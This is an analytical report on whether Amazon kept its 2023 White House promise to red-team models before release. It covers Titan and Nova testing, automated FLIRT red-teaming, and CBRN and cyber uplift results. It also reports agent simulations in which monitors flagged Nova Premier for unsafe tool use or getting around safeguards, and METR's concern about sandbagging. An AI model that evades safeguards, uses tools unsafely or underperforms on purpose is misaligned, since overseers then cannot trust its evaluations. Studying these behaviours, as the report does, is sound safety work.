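# Amazon's 2023 White House commitment to red-team its AI models before release

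## What Amazon promised in July 2023

On 21 July 2023, President Biden announced that seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. The first, which this report calls the 2023 commitment, is a promise to red-team AI models. Red-teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it produce harmful output or reveal dangerous abilities, for instance by posing as a user who wants help with a weapon. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, similarly defines it on its website as a simulated attack to find weaknesses a bad actor might exploit. Amazon had a family of generative models called Titan at the time, and introduced a newer family called Nova in 2024.

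Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* found no compliance mechanism in the announcement, but it identified an indirect route to enforcement through the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices and has treated companies' broken public promises as possible violations. The Associated Press article *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Companies also did not need an outside body's approval before releasing a model. According to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023), they had to report risks such as bias but not eliminate them. A company could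 therefore release a model despite finding a serious problem in testing and still have kept its promise to test.

### The wording

The full text stands in a short document, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The first commitment opens with a promise of "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The testing has to look at how people could misuse a model, at harm to society and at threats to national security, with biology and hacking as the named examples. The paragraph beneath it holds most of the substance. There the companies commit to developing a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime", to drawing on "independent domain experts" for it, and to applying it to "all major public releases of new models within scope". In designing the regime they must give "significant attention" to five kinds of risk:

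- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a system making it easier to develop, design, acquire or use a weapon;
- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, with the caveat that the same abilities can serve defenders;
- the effects of a system's interaction with other systems and its use of tools, including control of physical equipment;
- the capacity of a model to copy itself;
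- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

The list omits nuclear weapons, although the field's usual abbreviation is CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. "Significant attention" is also a fairly soft phrase, because it governs how a company designs its testing but sets no minimum number of tests, testers or hours. The document treats red-teaming as one part of a larger class of "safety and capability evaluations". That class includes fixed sets of multiple-choice questions about virology, but nobody attacks the model in such a test, so a good score is weak evidence that a company kept a promise to red-team.

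The preamble describes a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", which it explains as testing the systems, having outsiders test them and publishing the results. The first commitment itself does not use the word "before". In his speech that day, Biden described the duty much as the preamble does (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The clearest statement on timing is in the fact sheet that the White House issued with the full text, which AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In it, the companies promise that both their own staff and outsiders will test the security of AI systems "before their release", with independent experts doing part of the work.

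It seems fair to hold Amazon to testing before release, although that timing comes from the text around the red-teaming commitment and not from the commitment itself. The preamble and the fact sheet support this reading. There is also a hint in the sixth commitment, on public reporting, which calls for the results of adversarial testing "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". Such testing makes little sense once the model is already on sale.

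Amazon published its own account on the same day. It repeated the opening sentence of the first commitment nearly word for word, explaining red-teaming as "adversarial-style testing", but left out the independent experts, the detailed list of risks and any mention of timing. Little can be inferred from these omissions, because Amazon's page reproduces only the headline of each of the eight commitments, without the explanatory text. About a week later, Amazon wrote that it had "signed" the commitments at the White House and expressed no reservations about any part of them.

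| | Full text | White House fact sheet | Amazon's page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| External testing | Yes, drawing on independent domain experts | Yes, partly by independent experts | Yes, with no mention of experts |
| Timing | "Before" only in the preamble | Before release | No mention |
| Risks | Five kinds, in detail | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, societal effects | Misuse, societal risks, bio, cyber |
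| Models | More powerful than the "current industry frontier" | "Their AI systems", without a limit | Future models more powerful than any then released |

For each Amazon release, an outsider can check whether Amazon's staff red-teamed the model, whether people outside the company did, whether the testing happened before release, and whether it covered biological, cyber and societal risks. Those three risks appear in all three documents, but tool use and self-copying appear only in the full text. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored every signatory and divided the commitment into nearly the same checks, but did not score timing.

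The promise to report test results is in the sixth commitment, which lets a company withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible. Wang and colleagues therefore allow that a company may have done what it promised without leaving any public evidence. That is right about results, but the last sentence of the first commitment also has the companies "publicly disclosing their red-teaming and safety procedures" in the same reports. So if Amazon released a model within scope and published nothing about how it had red-teamed it, Amazon would have failed to describe its procedures as promised, though it might still have run the tests.

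### Which models the promise covers

All of this applies only to models "within scope". Where the commitments "mention particular models", the scope clause limits them to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gives the example of models more powerful than any "currently released", and lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 among those already released.

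Amazon's Titan was among the models that marked the frontier. The promise covered only models more powerful than those listed, so it excluded the existing Titan models. A later Amazon model would have to surpass every model on the list, including OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest language model there. Tim Fist pointed this out within days in a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He wrote in Scharre, Depp and Fist (2023), *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, that the commitments do not cover any system that is only as capable as GPT-4 or less capable.

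The clause leaves the meaning of "current" open. If it means current in July 2023, the bar stays where GPT-4 set it, and more new models, including Amazon's, clear it as the technology improves. If it means current on the day a company releases its model, the bar rises with every advance by a competitor, and the promise binds only a company that is about to take the lead. A company that always trailed the leader by a few months would never have to test its models under the promise.

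Amazon's own figures show how much depends on this. In April 2025 the company released Nova Premier, then its most capable model for text, images and video, and published a table comparing it with rival models (Amazon, 2025). Selected results follow, in percent, with Amazon's 95% margins of error for the first test.

| Test | Nova Premier | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 57.1 ±6.9 | 68.0 ±6.5 | 71.4 ±6.3 |
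| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.4 | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 16.0 | 18.0 | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.4 | 62.3 | 38.0 |
| OCRBench-v2 (reading documents) | 56.9 | 47.9 | 53.4 |
| TallyQA (counting objects in images) | 61.5 | 53.2 | 52.3 |

On GPQA Diamond, the gap to GPT-4.5 is larger than the margins of error can explain, while the ranges for Nova Premier and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet overlap slightly. Nova Premier had the top score on four of the seventeen tests: the two in the last rows above, one on understanding long videos and one on locating text on web pages. The Claude scores come from the model with its extended "thinking" mode switched off, so the comparison, if anything, favors Amazon. The table is good evidence that Nova Premier was not "overall more powerful" than the industry frontier in April 2025, because a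 developer has every reason to present its new model well.

On the moving reading, then, the 2023 commitment did not require Amazon to red-team Nova Premier, though Amazon did test the model and reported doing so. On the fixed reading, the commitment very probably did require red-teaming. The table has no column for GPT-4, so it can't confirm this, but Amazon compared Nova Premier with systems released well after GPT-4, and it would be surprising if the model had failed to beat the best one available in July 2023.

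The fixed reading is the more natural of the two. The parenthesis names particular models that were already on the market, which a moving bar would not require. Amazon also paraphrased the scope as "future" models more powerful than any "currently released", which compares future models with those available at the time of the announcement. The moving reading would leave most of the seven signatories with no duty to test most of the time, which would be an odd commitment to announce at the White House. But the list of names follows an "e.g.", so the names may only illustrate a frontier that everyone expected to move. No one defined "overall more powerful" either, so on both readings it is open to dispute whether the term covers a model that leads at counting objects but trails at science.

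The clause did not cover Amazon's less capable models, which through their wider use can produce the most frequent cases of misuse. On 16 August 2023 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and urged him to extend all the commitments to those models. Warner (2023) wrote that vendors such as Amazon "do not appear inclined" to do so. His letters to the other signatories contained the same sentence, so it reflects his reading of the clause more than a finding about Amazon in particular.

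The administration changed the wording in September 2023, when eight more companies joined. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), their promise covers any model more powerful than the most advanced one the company itself has produced, whereas the July threshold was the industry's frontier. The September text is looser in one respect, since companies promise to consider the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Amazon agreed to the July text. If it had agreed to the September one, Nova Premier would be covered however one reads "current", because it beat its predecessor Nova Pro on nearly every test in Amazon's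 table.

### How long the promise lasts

The companies said they intend the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The commitments have no end date and are not tied to any one president's term.

Biden followed the commitments with an executive order on AI, number 14110, on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to the statutory notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* record. Wang and colleagues state explicitly that the revocation did not affect the commitments. The companies had made them three months before the order, and nothing in them depended on it. Companies also still treated the commitments as in force after the order was issued, although it could be read as a regulation on substantially the same issues, which would have ended the promise in 2023. Apple joined in July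 2024, nine months after the order, which would have been pointless if the commitments had lapsed. That year, in an article marking their first anniversary, Amazon endorsed them and wrote that it was "operationalizing our global commitments" by building guardrails into its AI products. Its examples were invisible watermarks and documentation for customers, and it did not mention red-teaming.

No federal rule had clearly replaced the promise by mid-2026. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump signed an order on 2 June letting the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, if their developers agree. The order expressly disclaims any intent to create a licensing or preclearance regime, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). New York and California have passed laws on frontier models,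 while a federal framework was still a discussion draft when Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, surveyed the field that month. State laws are harder to assess because the July 2023 text does not specify whose regulations count. Its preamble looks ahead to executive action and bipartisan legislation by the Biden administration, which suggests that the drafters had national rules in mind, and if so, Amazon's promise was still in effect.

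## What Amazon reported about Titan and the first Nova models, 2023 to 2024

Three months after making the 2023 commitment, Amazon described in writing how it tested Titan. Ahead of an international AI safety summit in Britain, the UK government (2023) had asked several leading AI companies to outline their safety policies in nine areas, including model evaluations and red-teaming. AGORA archives Amazon's reply as *AI Safety Summit* (2023).

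Amazon wrote there that it assessed Titan through use-case analysis, threat modeling (working out who might attack a system, and how) and red-teaming. It asked whether a model made harm more likely or more severe than internet access alone would, and concluded that the Titan models did not. It tested during development, before release and afterwards, and when its developers lacked the knowledge to assess a risk, it engaged others, including "external red teaming vendors". On its face, this matches much of the 2023 commitment, because it includes internal and external testing and starts before release. But Amazon named no vendor, described no individual test and gave no figures, so nobody outside the company could check its conclusion.

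Britain also asked companies under what conditions they would consider it unsafe to keep deploying a model. Amazon answered with open research questions about how to measure capabilities. It did not publish a policy on this, the Frontier Model Safety Framework, until February 2025.

### The Titan service cards

At the time of the summit, only selected customers could use Titan Text, and AWS was still writing an AI Service Card for it. Service cards are AWS's form of model card. They describe to customers what a service is for, how AWS designed it and how it performed on some example tests.

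AWS (2023) made two language models, Titan Text Express and Titan Text Lite, generally available on 29 November 2023. It announced an image model, Titan Image Generator, the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS rolls out new Titan AI models for image and text generation* (2023). AWS (2024) listed the image model's card among its new cards a year later, in December 2024, and the card covers the model's second version. The largest language model, Titan Text Premier, had a card when AWS released the model on 7 May 2024, and the release text, AWS (2024), pointed readers to it. AWS revises its cards, though, so a card's date identifies the model version but doesn't prove that every sentence was there on release day.

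*Amazon Titan Text Premier*, AWS's card for the language model, describes "independent red-teaming" by "a large team of skilled evaluators" who probed each candidate version for problems with safety, security, privacy, accuracy and fairness. AWS does not identify the evaluators or their employer. They may have come from inside Amazon, because the company's summit reply also used "independent" for teams separate from the group that builds the service.

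Each round of attack and repair reduced "highly undesired completions" by 3.5% on average. AWS gives neither the number of rounds nor the starting rate. If the 3.5% is a relative reduction, about 70% of the original undesired completions would remain after ten rounds. In the card, AWS also reports an automated test on its own mixture of harmless prompts and adversarial prompts meant to draw out violence, insults, stereotypes and similar content. Titan Text Premier gave harmful responses 0.68% of the time and wrongly declined 2.1% of the harmless prompts. The 0.68% is hard to judge because AWS does not disclose the mixture. If AWS counted over all the prompts and only one in ten was adversarial, the model failed on nearly 7% of the adversarial prompts.

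The image model's card, AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator*, also describes red-teaming by unnamed "skilled evaluators". Their prompts covered more than 15 categories, such as child safety, hate, self-harm and violence. A single round of red-teaming made the second version 8% better than the first at blocking harmful images. The system blocked 90% of a separate set of prompts asking for harmful images.

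In that card, AWS also writes that its safeguards "accurately block 96.7% of toxic content" in a set of about 2,000 prompts, with 78.9% recall. By the card's definitions, recall is the share of toxic prompts that the system blocks, so about a fifth of them got through. The 96.7% also counts harmless prompts the system rightly allowed, and the two figures are consistent only if toxic prompts made up at most about 16% of the set. AWS did report some unflattering results plainly. When it asked for pictures of people in 14 occupations, 99% of the housekeepers were women.

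AWS published no biological test and no test of offensive cyber ability in either card or in the summit reply. Both cards have nearly the same paragraph on CBRN risks, in which AWS sees "no indications" that the model increases access to information about such threats, compared with internet searches, science articles and paid experts. AWS adds that it will "continue testing", which implies that it had done some testing, but it gives no method, tester or number of questions. This baseline is more lenient than the one Amazon used in October 2023, when it compared Titan with the internet alone, because a model could help a novice a great deal and still offer nothing that a paid expert could not. The conclusion may well be right for models as modest as these, but AWS's own statement is the only support for it.

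For cyber risks, the summit reply describes penetration testing, in which hired or in-house hackers try to break into Amazon's own systems. This protects the service and its customers but does not measure whether Titan could help someone attack other people's systems, which was the concern in the White House text. Titan Text Premier can write code in several programming languages, but its card reports no test of whether it would write malicious code.

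The scope clause exempted Titan models that already existed in July 2023, so gaps in their record do not breach the promise. AWS still cited the White House commitments in both CBRN paragraphs as its reason for sharing what it learns about these threats with other developers.

### How Amazon red-teamed Nova

Amazon published far more about Nova than about Titan. It introduced Nova in December 2024 with five models: Nova Micro, which handles only text; Nova Lite and Nova Pro, which also accept images, documents and video; Nova Canvas, which makes images; and Nova Reel, which makes short videos. AWS issued service cards for all five that month, but the main source on testing is *The Amazon Nova Family of Models: Technical Report and Model Card* (archived version, Amazon 2025).

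Nova Pro was not the strongest model on the market. In Amazon's comparison, it answered 46.9% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA correctly, against 58.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the threshold in the scope clause rises as the industry's models improve, the commitment did not require Amazon to test Nova. Yet Amazon wrote that it had outsiders red-team its models "in accordance with our commitment to the US White House". Amazon either read the clause as setting a fixed threshold or chose not to rely on it.

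Amazon used software, its own staff and outside organisations to red-team its models. It says fixed tests show how a model responds when users state a harmful aim openly, but red-teaming is needed to test how it responds when they disguise that aim.

The staff team consisted of trained data analysts and subject-matter experts. They began with adversarial prompts written by hand and varied the language, structure and medium, for instance by combining text with images. They assessed each variation by whether it produced a prohibited response, how likely it was to succeed and how new it was to that version of the model. They identified or developed more than 300 techniques, which they tried singly and in combination. After each round, the patterns of failure guided the next stage of development, so this testing took place before release.

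For the automated part Amazon adapted FLIRT (Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming), a method its researchers published in 2024. It works as a loop:

1. Human evaluators pick out "seed" prompts that may draw a prohibited response, for each category of risk.
2. A separate language model receives some of the seeds as examples, with instructions, and writes new prompts of the same kind. It picks up the pattern from the examples in its input, without retraining, hence "in-context".
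3. The model under test responds to the new prompts, and Amazon evaluates the responses.
4. The prompts that succeeded become examples for the next round, and the cycle repeats a chosen number of times.

Because each round builds on earlier successes, the method is good at exploring a weakness once someone has found it. Amazon can also easily rerun it on every new version. It seems less suited to finding a danger that no human thought to include among the seeds. Amazon also used it to test whether a model refuses harmless requests.

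Amazon published no success rate for the staff's attacks or the automated ones. It reported that the staff had more than 300 techniques, but not how many still worked on the models that customers received.

### The outside testers

Amazon named four outside organisations, an improvement on the Titan cards, which did not name their evaluators. Three of the four worked on CBRN risks. The table lists what Amazon disclosed about each of the four.

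| Tester | Subject | Test | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveFence, a content-safety firm | Hate speech, political misinformation, extremism, resistance to manipulation | Over 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories | None |
| Deloitte Consulting (the former Gryphon Scientific team) | Biology | 30 questions, with follow-up on worrying answers | None |
| Gomes Group, Carnegie Mellon University | Chemistry | Two hands-on scenarios; automated tests on 39 hazardous and 362 common chemicals | "Consistent accuracy" in one test, without a figure |
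| Nemesys Insights | Radiological and nuclear | Two planning scenarios with eight experts, then further prompts and uplift studies | None |

Deloitte's work comes closest to the biological testing that the White House text called for. Deloitte asked 30 questions to test for scientific knowledge and reasoning that could help someone develop or use a biological weapon. The evaluators judged the answers for accuracy and for usefulness to a person intending harm, then probed further wherever the model had first given "potentially concerning information". That wording suggests that some answers caused concern, but Amazon does not report how many, or what the follow-up found. Thirty questions are few for a field as broad as biology, although the follow-up extended the testing beyond them.

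The largest chemistry test was probably the least alarming, because it covered ordinary safety information. The Gomes Group used 1,810 prompts, five for each of the 362 common chemicals, to see whether the model could supply the ratings for the "NFPA diamond", the colored sign that warns firefighters of a substance's hazards. The 39 hazardous chemicals, which included controlled drugs and chemical warfare agents, matter more for the 2023 commitment, but Amazon discloses only that the group ran three automated evaluations on them.

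Nemesys split its eight experts into two teams, which spent six hours drawing up and refining plans for two scenarios, one involving a radioactive source and the other highly enriched uranium. Uplift studies followed, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task beyond what other sources already give them. Such studies need a comparison with people who work without the model, but Amazon describes no such comparison and reports no measured uplift. Two teams of experts could find a serious flaw, but they are too few to show that none exists, and they cannot show how much the model would help a novice.

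ActiveFence, since renamed Alice, has published its own account of the work. Alice writes that Nova underwent extensive red-teaming "before deployment", which is consistent with Amazon's statement that it revised the models during development in response to the testers' feedback. Alice had been Amazon's contractor and was promoting its services, so it is not a neutral source, but there is little reason to doubt either company about the timing.

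Cyber risk is the weakest part of the Nova record. None of the four outsiders tested whether a model could help with hacking. ActiveFence's security prompts examined only whether an attacker could manipulate the model or extract sensitive information from it. Amazon wrote that its in-house work "includes all aspects of Cybersecurity red teaming" but added no detail. It also described no test of whether a model could copy itself, another risk on the White House list. It did announce a new partnership with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, to inform its goals for keeping models controllable.

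Amazon also did not say which of the five models each organisation tested, or whether they tested the bare model or the finished product, in which separate moderation models screen inputs and outputs. Both omissions make it unclear how widely any results would apply. The second matters because a test of the product mostly measures its safeguards rather than what the bare model can do.

### Amazon's answer to the Brennan Center

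On 18 December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked Amazon what specific actions it had taken to meet the White House commitments. It requested a reply by 16 January 2025, preferably organized by numbered commitment. Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon on 28 January, after a colleague explained that staff absences had delayed the reply.

Amazon's reply opens with its eight principles of responsible AI instead of following the numbered commitments. It then turns to encryption, private network connections and a risk management certification, which have little to do with red-teaming. Google, answering the same request, copied out each White House commitment and listed its work beneath it. Google's red-teaming entries contain no test results either, but the numbered format makes it easy to see where a company has little to report.

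Schrantz wrote that Amazon had done "extensive in-house testing across a range of threat domains" while building Nova. It had also worked with other companies to "develop red-teaming methods" that drew on their expertise in areas such as CBRN risks and "model deception capabilities" (a model's ability to mislead people). Schrantz named none of the outside testers. The Nova report, published weeks earlier, was more specific, naming them and describing how they carried out tests as well as helping to devise methods.

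The reference to deception is new, since none of the four organisations in the Nova report worked on it. METR may be the partner Schrantz meant, but the reply does not name a partner or describe a test.

Schrantz did not mention Titan, although AWS had released three Titan language models and an image generator since July 2023. The reply's general claim about red-teaming covers only Amazon's "most advanced foundation models", which by January 2025 were the Nova models. Schrantz therefore did not identify Titan's "independent" evaluators or say whether any of them worked outside Amazon.

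## What Amazon tested in Nova Premier, Nova 2.0 Lite and Ergo, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025, soon after replying to the Brennan Center, Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework. In it, Amazon picks out three dangerous abilities and sets a critical capability threshold for each. A model crosses a threshold if it can do one of the following:

- give interactive, expert-level instruction that would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon, beyond what public research and existing tools allow;
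- enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, to discover new high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation;
- replace human researchers and fully automate the development of AI models that pose severe risks, for instance by speeding up work on CBRN weapons or hacking methods.

These thresholds are high. A model reaches the CBRN threshold only if its help would enable a non-expert to make and use a weapon, so it could help a good deal with one stage of making a weapon and still fall below the threshold. A model that Amazon reports as below a threshold may therefore still give dangerous help.

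Amazon commits to evaluating each new frontier model in two stages before deployment. A "maximal capability evaluation" establishes the most the model can do, and a "safeguards evaluation" then checks whether its protections are adequate. If a model has reached a capability threshold, Amazon will not deploy it without safeguards that stop users from drawing out that capability and that protect the model's weights (its parameters) from unauthorized access. Amazon then tests the model again with the safeguards in place. The testers report their results to the senior vice president for the model's development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership decides whether to release the model, and no outside body has a say in that decision under the framework.

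The framework is firmer than the 2023 commitment on timing because it explicitly places testing before deployment. Amazon also promises in the framework to publish information about each evaluation "in connection with the launch". However, the framework covers a narrower range of risks than the commitment, leaving societal risks such as bias to Amazon's ordinary red-teaming.

### Nova Premier

Nova Premier was the first model for which Amazon reported results under the framework. In the model card of 30 April 2025, Amazon placed it below all three thresholds but gave no scores from the safety tests. The outside red-teamers it named were the four organisations that had tested the first Nova models and a new one, Innodata. This time Nemesys Insights looked at threats to nuclear facilities.

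*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reported the scores about ten weeks later, on 7 July. All seven authors worked for Amazon, which also refers readers to the paper in its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a collection of companies' accounts of how they manage AI risks. Amazon had promised only to publish "information" at launch, so the April card probably met the commitment, but for those ten weeks outsiders had no figures to check Amazon's conclusions against.

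The most troubling figures concern biology. Nemesys gave the model 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems, and left out any question that appeared word for word in a well-known public test. Three experts scored each answer blind, from 0 to 10, for accuracy, completeness and safety. The model refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected 18% and directly answered the other 65% (78 prompts), including 44 that experts had marked as questions it should definitely not answer.

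Krishna and colleagues report this as a "61% false-negative rate" without stating the denominator. It can't be the 78 direct answers, since 44 of 78 is 56%. The figure would fit if the experts had marked 72 of the 120 prompts as off limits, which would mean the model directly answered about three in five of the questions it should have refused. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness, so they were mostly correct but left things out.

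Nemesys described its analysis as limited and exploratory. It concluded that the model "routinely" showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats. Amazon had written in the model card that Nova Premier was below the CBRN threshold and that its deployment "does not pose an elevated security risk". Nemesys's finding is compatible with the claim about the threshold, because a model that has one necessary ability but lacks the others is still below it. The claim about security risk is much harder to reconcile with the model's 44 direct answers to questions that experts wanted refused. Krishna and colleagues do not date the Nemesys analysis, so Amazon may not have had these results when it wrote the card. They also do not describe a comparison group, which an uplift study needs.

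Amazon tested cyber risk with 40 public capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises solved by retrieving a hidden string. Nova Premier knew more about security than Nova Pro but solved no more of the challenges. Krishna and colleagues infer that the added knowledge did not make the model better at attacking, but their own reading of the transcripts weakens that inference. Content filters stopped the model before it could finish one challenge, and the researchers suggest that several other failures came more from caution instilled in training than from a lack of technical knowledge. If so, the score partly reflects the safeguards, whereas the framework calls for testing the most the model can do.

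Amazon's own security teams did the cyber red-teaming. They tried to get the model to help write malicious software and find unknown flaws in open-source code, and they judged the model below the threshold. Krishna and colleagues credit the model's deflections and the content filters for this result, but they don't report how many attempts the teams made or how many succeeded. They name no outside tester for cyber, which was also the weakest part of the record on the first Nova models.

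To test for signs of automated AI research, Amazon ran 100 rounds of a simulation. In each round, one AI agent generated a scenario, and several copies of Nova Premier then cooperated or competed on a research goal, with access to realistic software tools. Other models checked for behavior such as unsafe tool use or getting around safeguards. They flagged such behavior in 56% of the scenarios with Nova Premier, compared with 33% with Nova Pro under the same conditions. A gap that wide over 100 rounds is unlikely to be due to chance. Krishna and colleagues attribute it to the newer model's more complex interactions and report that, on review, nothing crossed a threshold. They do not describe the flagged behavior, so readers cannot tell how serious it was. The simulations are relevant to tool use, one of the five risks in the White House text.

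METR, the nonprofit that had given Amazon feedback on the framework, reviewed logs from the simulation and transcripts from six tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems. It rescored the model's solutions by hand and found that every one either did not work or fell well short of the reference solution. It saw no precursors of sabotage or strategic deception and agreed that Nova Premier was below the threshold for automated AI research.

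METR also found that Amazon's content filters were running during the simulated scenarios. It advised Amazon to repeat some of the tests with safeguards off, to rule out sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability. Krishna and colleagues do not report whether Amazon did. The use of filters gives little reason to doubt METR's own verdict, because Nova Premier failed at ordinary engineering tasks that they were unlikely to block. It is a greater concern for the cyber tests, where the filters did intervene.

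### Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon went back to Nemesys for a far larger study of its next model, Nova 2.0 Lite, which is cheaper and can reason at length before it answers. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 800 people took part. Nemesys placed the model below the CBRN threshold overall but found a "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological domain, where the model's help improved the scientific and technical parts of attack planning. In response, Amazon expanded its safety filters and increased its monitoring of the topics concerned.

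Of the CBRN tests Amazon has described, this seems the closest to a real uplift study, and Amazon published an unwelcome result it could have withheld. But Krishna and colleagues describe the study in a single paragraph and do not report who the participants were, what resources the comparison group had or how large the uplift was. They also mention no later test, and give no other evidence, that the new filters reduced the uplift. Amazon did not break its own rule, because the framework requires a retest only when a model has reached a threshold.

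It is also unclear whether the safeguards were added before release. AWS dates the launch to 2 December 2025. Krishna and colleagues published on 27 January 2026, but did not date the study or the safeguards. In the model card from the launch, Amazon wrote that it was continuing its assessments and that "current evaluations with Nemesys" put Nova 2 below the CBRN threshold. The card does not mention radiological uplift. In January, Krishna and colleagues cited Nemesys's "final assessment".

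This sequence suggests that the study was still running when customers got the model, and that at least some of the safeguards came afterwards. This isn't certain, because the card covers the whole Nova 2 family and the unfinished work may have concerned Nova 2 Pro, a stronger model. Nemesys could also have found the radiological problem in time for Amazon to act before December. Amazon could settle this by publishing the dates when the study ended and when the safeguards were added.

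Krishna and colleagues also ran fixed tests of knowledge and skill, which show how the models' abilities changed. The scores are percentages. For Nova 2.0 Lite, the biology and chemistry scores come from whichever reasoning setting did best.

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology, multiple choice) | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| WMDP-Chem (hazardous chemistry, multiple choice) | 63 | 66 | 71 |
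| ProtocolQA (finding the fix for a faulty lab procedure) | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| BioLP-Bench (correcting lab procedures, open answers) | 11 | 23 | 24 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (troubleshooting virology lab work) | 15 | 30 | 29 |
| Cybench, without guidance (capture-the-flag) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Cybench, with guidance | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

Expert virologists average 22.1% on the virology test, even with internet access. If Amazon scored the models in the same way, both Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite beat the experts. Krishna and colleagues print the experts' average and the models' scores on the same page but don't compare them. Answering questions about what went wrong in a laboratory is very different from teaching a novice to work in one, so the scores alone do not show that either model crossed the threshold. They do make it harder to argue that the models provide no information beyond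 what a specialist could, which was roughly how AWS had reassured customers about Titan.

In the cyber tests, Nova 2.0 Lite solved four of Cybench's 40 challenges unaided and six with guidance, compared with one and three for Nova Premier. Krishna and colleagues call this a 7.5% improvement, meaning 7.5 percentage points. With so few challenges solved, part of the rise may be luck. Most of the gain came on challenges rated easy or very easy.

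Amazon then tested the model on Hack The Box, a set of practice networks for hackers. The model worked first on its own, then with extra context where it had failed, and finally as an assistant to a human. The testers used private challenges to make sure the model had not seen the solutions. They found only a marginal improvement, in cloud security, and concluded that the model was below the threshold. In one passage, Krishna and colleagues describe that threshold as enabling "a non-expert", whereas the framework refers to a moderately skilled person. A non-expert needs more help, so a model would be more likely to stay below the threshold under that wording. This may be loose drafting, since their conclusion refers to moderately skilled attackers.

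As with Nova Premier, Amazon names no outside tester for offensive cyber ability. It hired several outside firms, including Gray Swan and Enkrypt AI, to test the Nova 2 models' guardrails, but the model card has no results from them.

METR again agreed that the model was below the threshold for automated AI research, and this time the paper includes METR's full statement. METR said it relied "primarily on evaluation results that Amazon shared", namely RE-Bench transcripts and scores on standard benchmarks. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out severe under-elicitation, meaning tests that fail to bring out what a model can do. METR therefore checked Amazon's work but did not attack the model itself. This outside review is useful, but it depends on Amazon having run the right tests and shared the right material. Amazon wrote in the launch card that it had also run its research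 simulations on the Nova 2 models. Krishna and colleagues give no results from those simulations, so it is unclear whether the share of flagged scenarios rose again.

### Ergo

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a model for software engineering and other long tasks, with open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. In its announcement, Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other models on tests of coding, science and professional work. On Amazon's in-house software engineering test, Ergo scored 65.4%, ahead of every other open model in the comparison but well behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 85.3%. The 2023 commitment therefore covers Ergo only if the threshold in its scope clause was fixed in July 2023.

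Those scores measure how useful Ergo is and don't show whether anyone red-teamed it. Under the framework, that information belongs in a model's documentation. Ergo has one model card on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site where Amazon also posted the weights, and another for customers of Bedrock, AWS's model service. In Ergo's license, as KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) points out, Amazon states that it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants.

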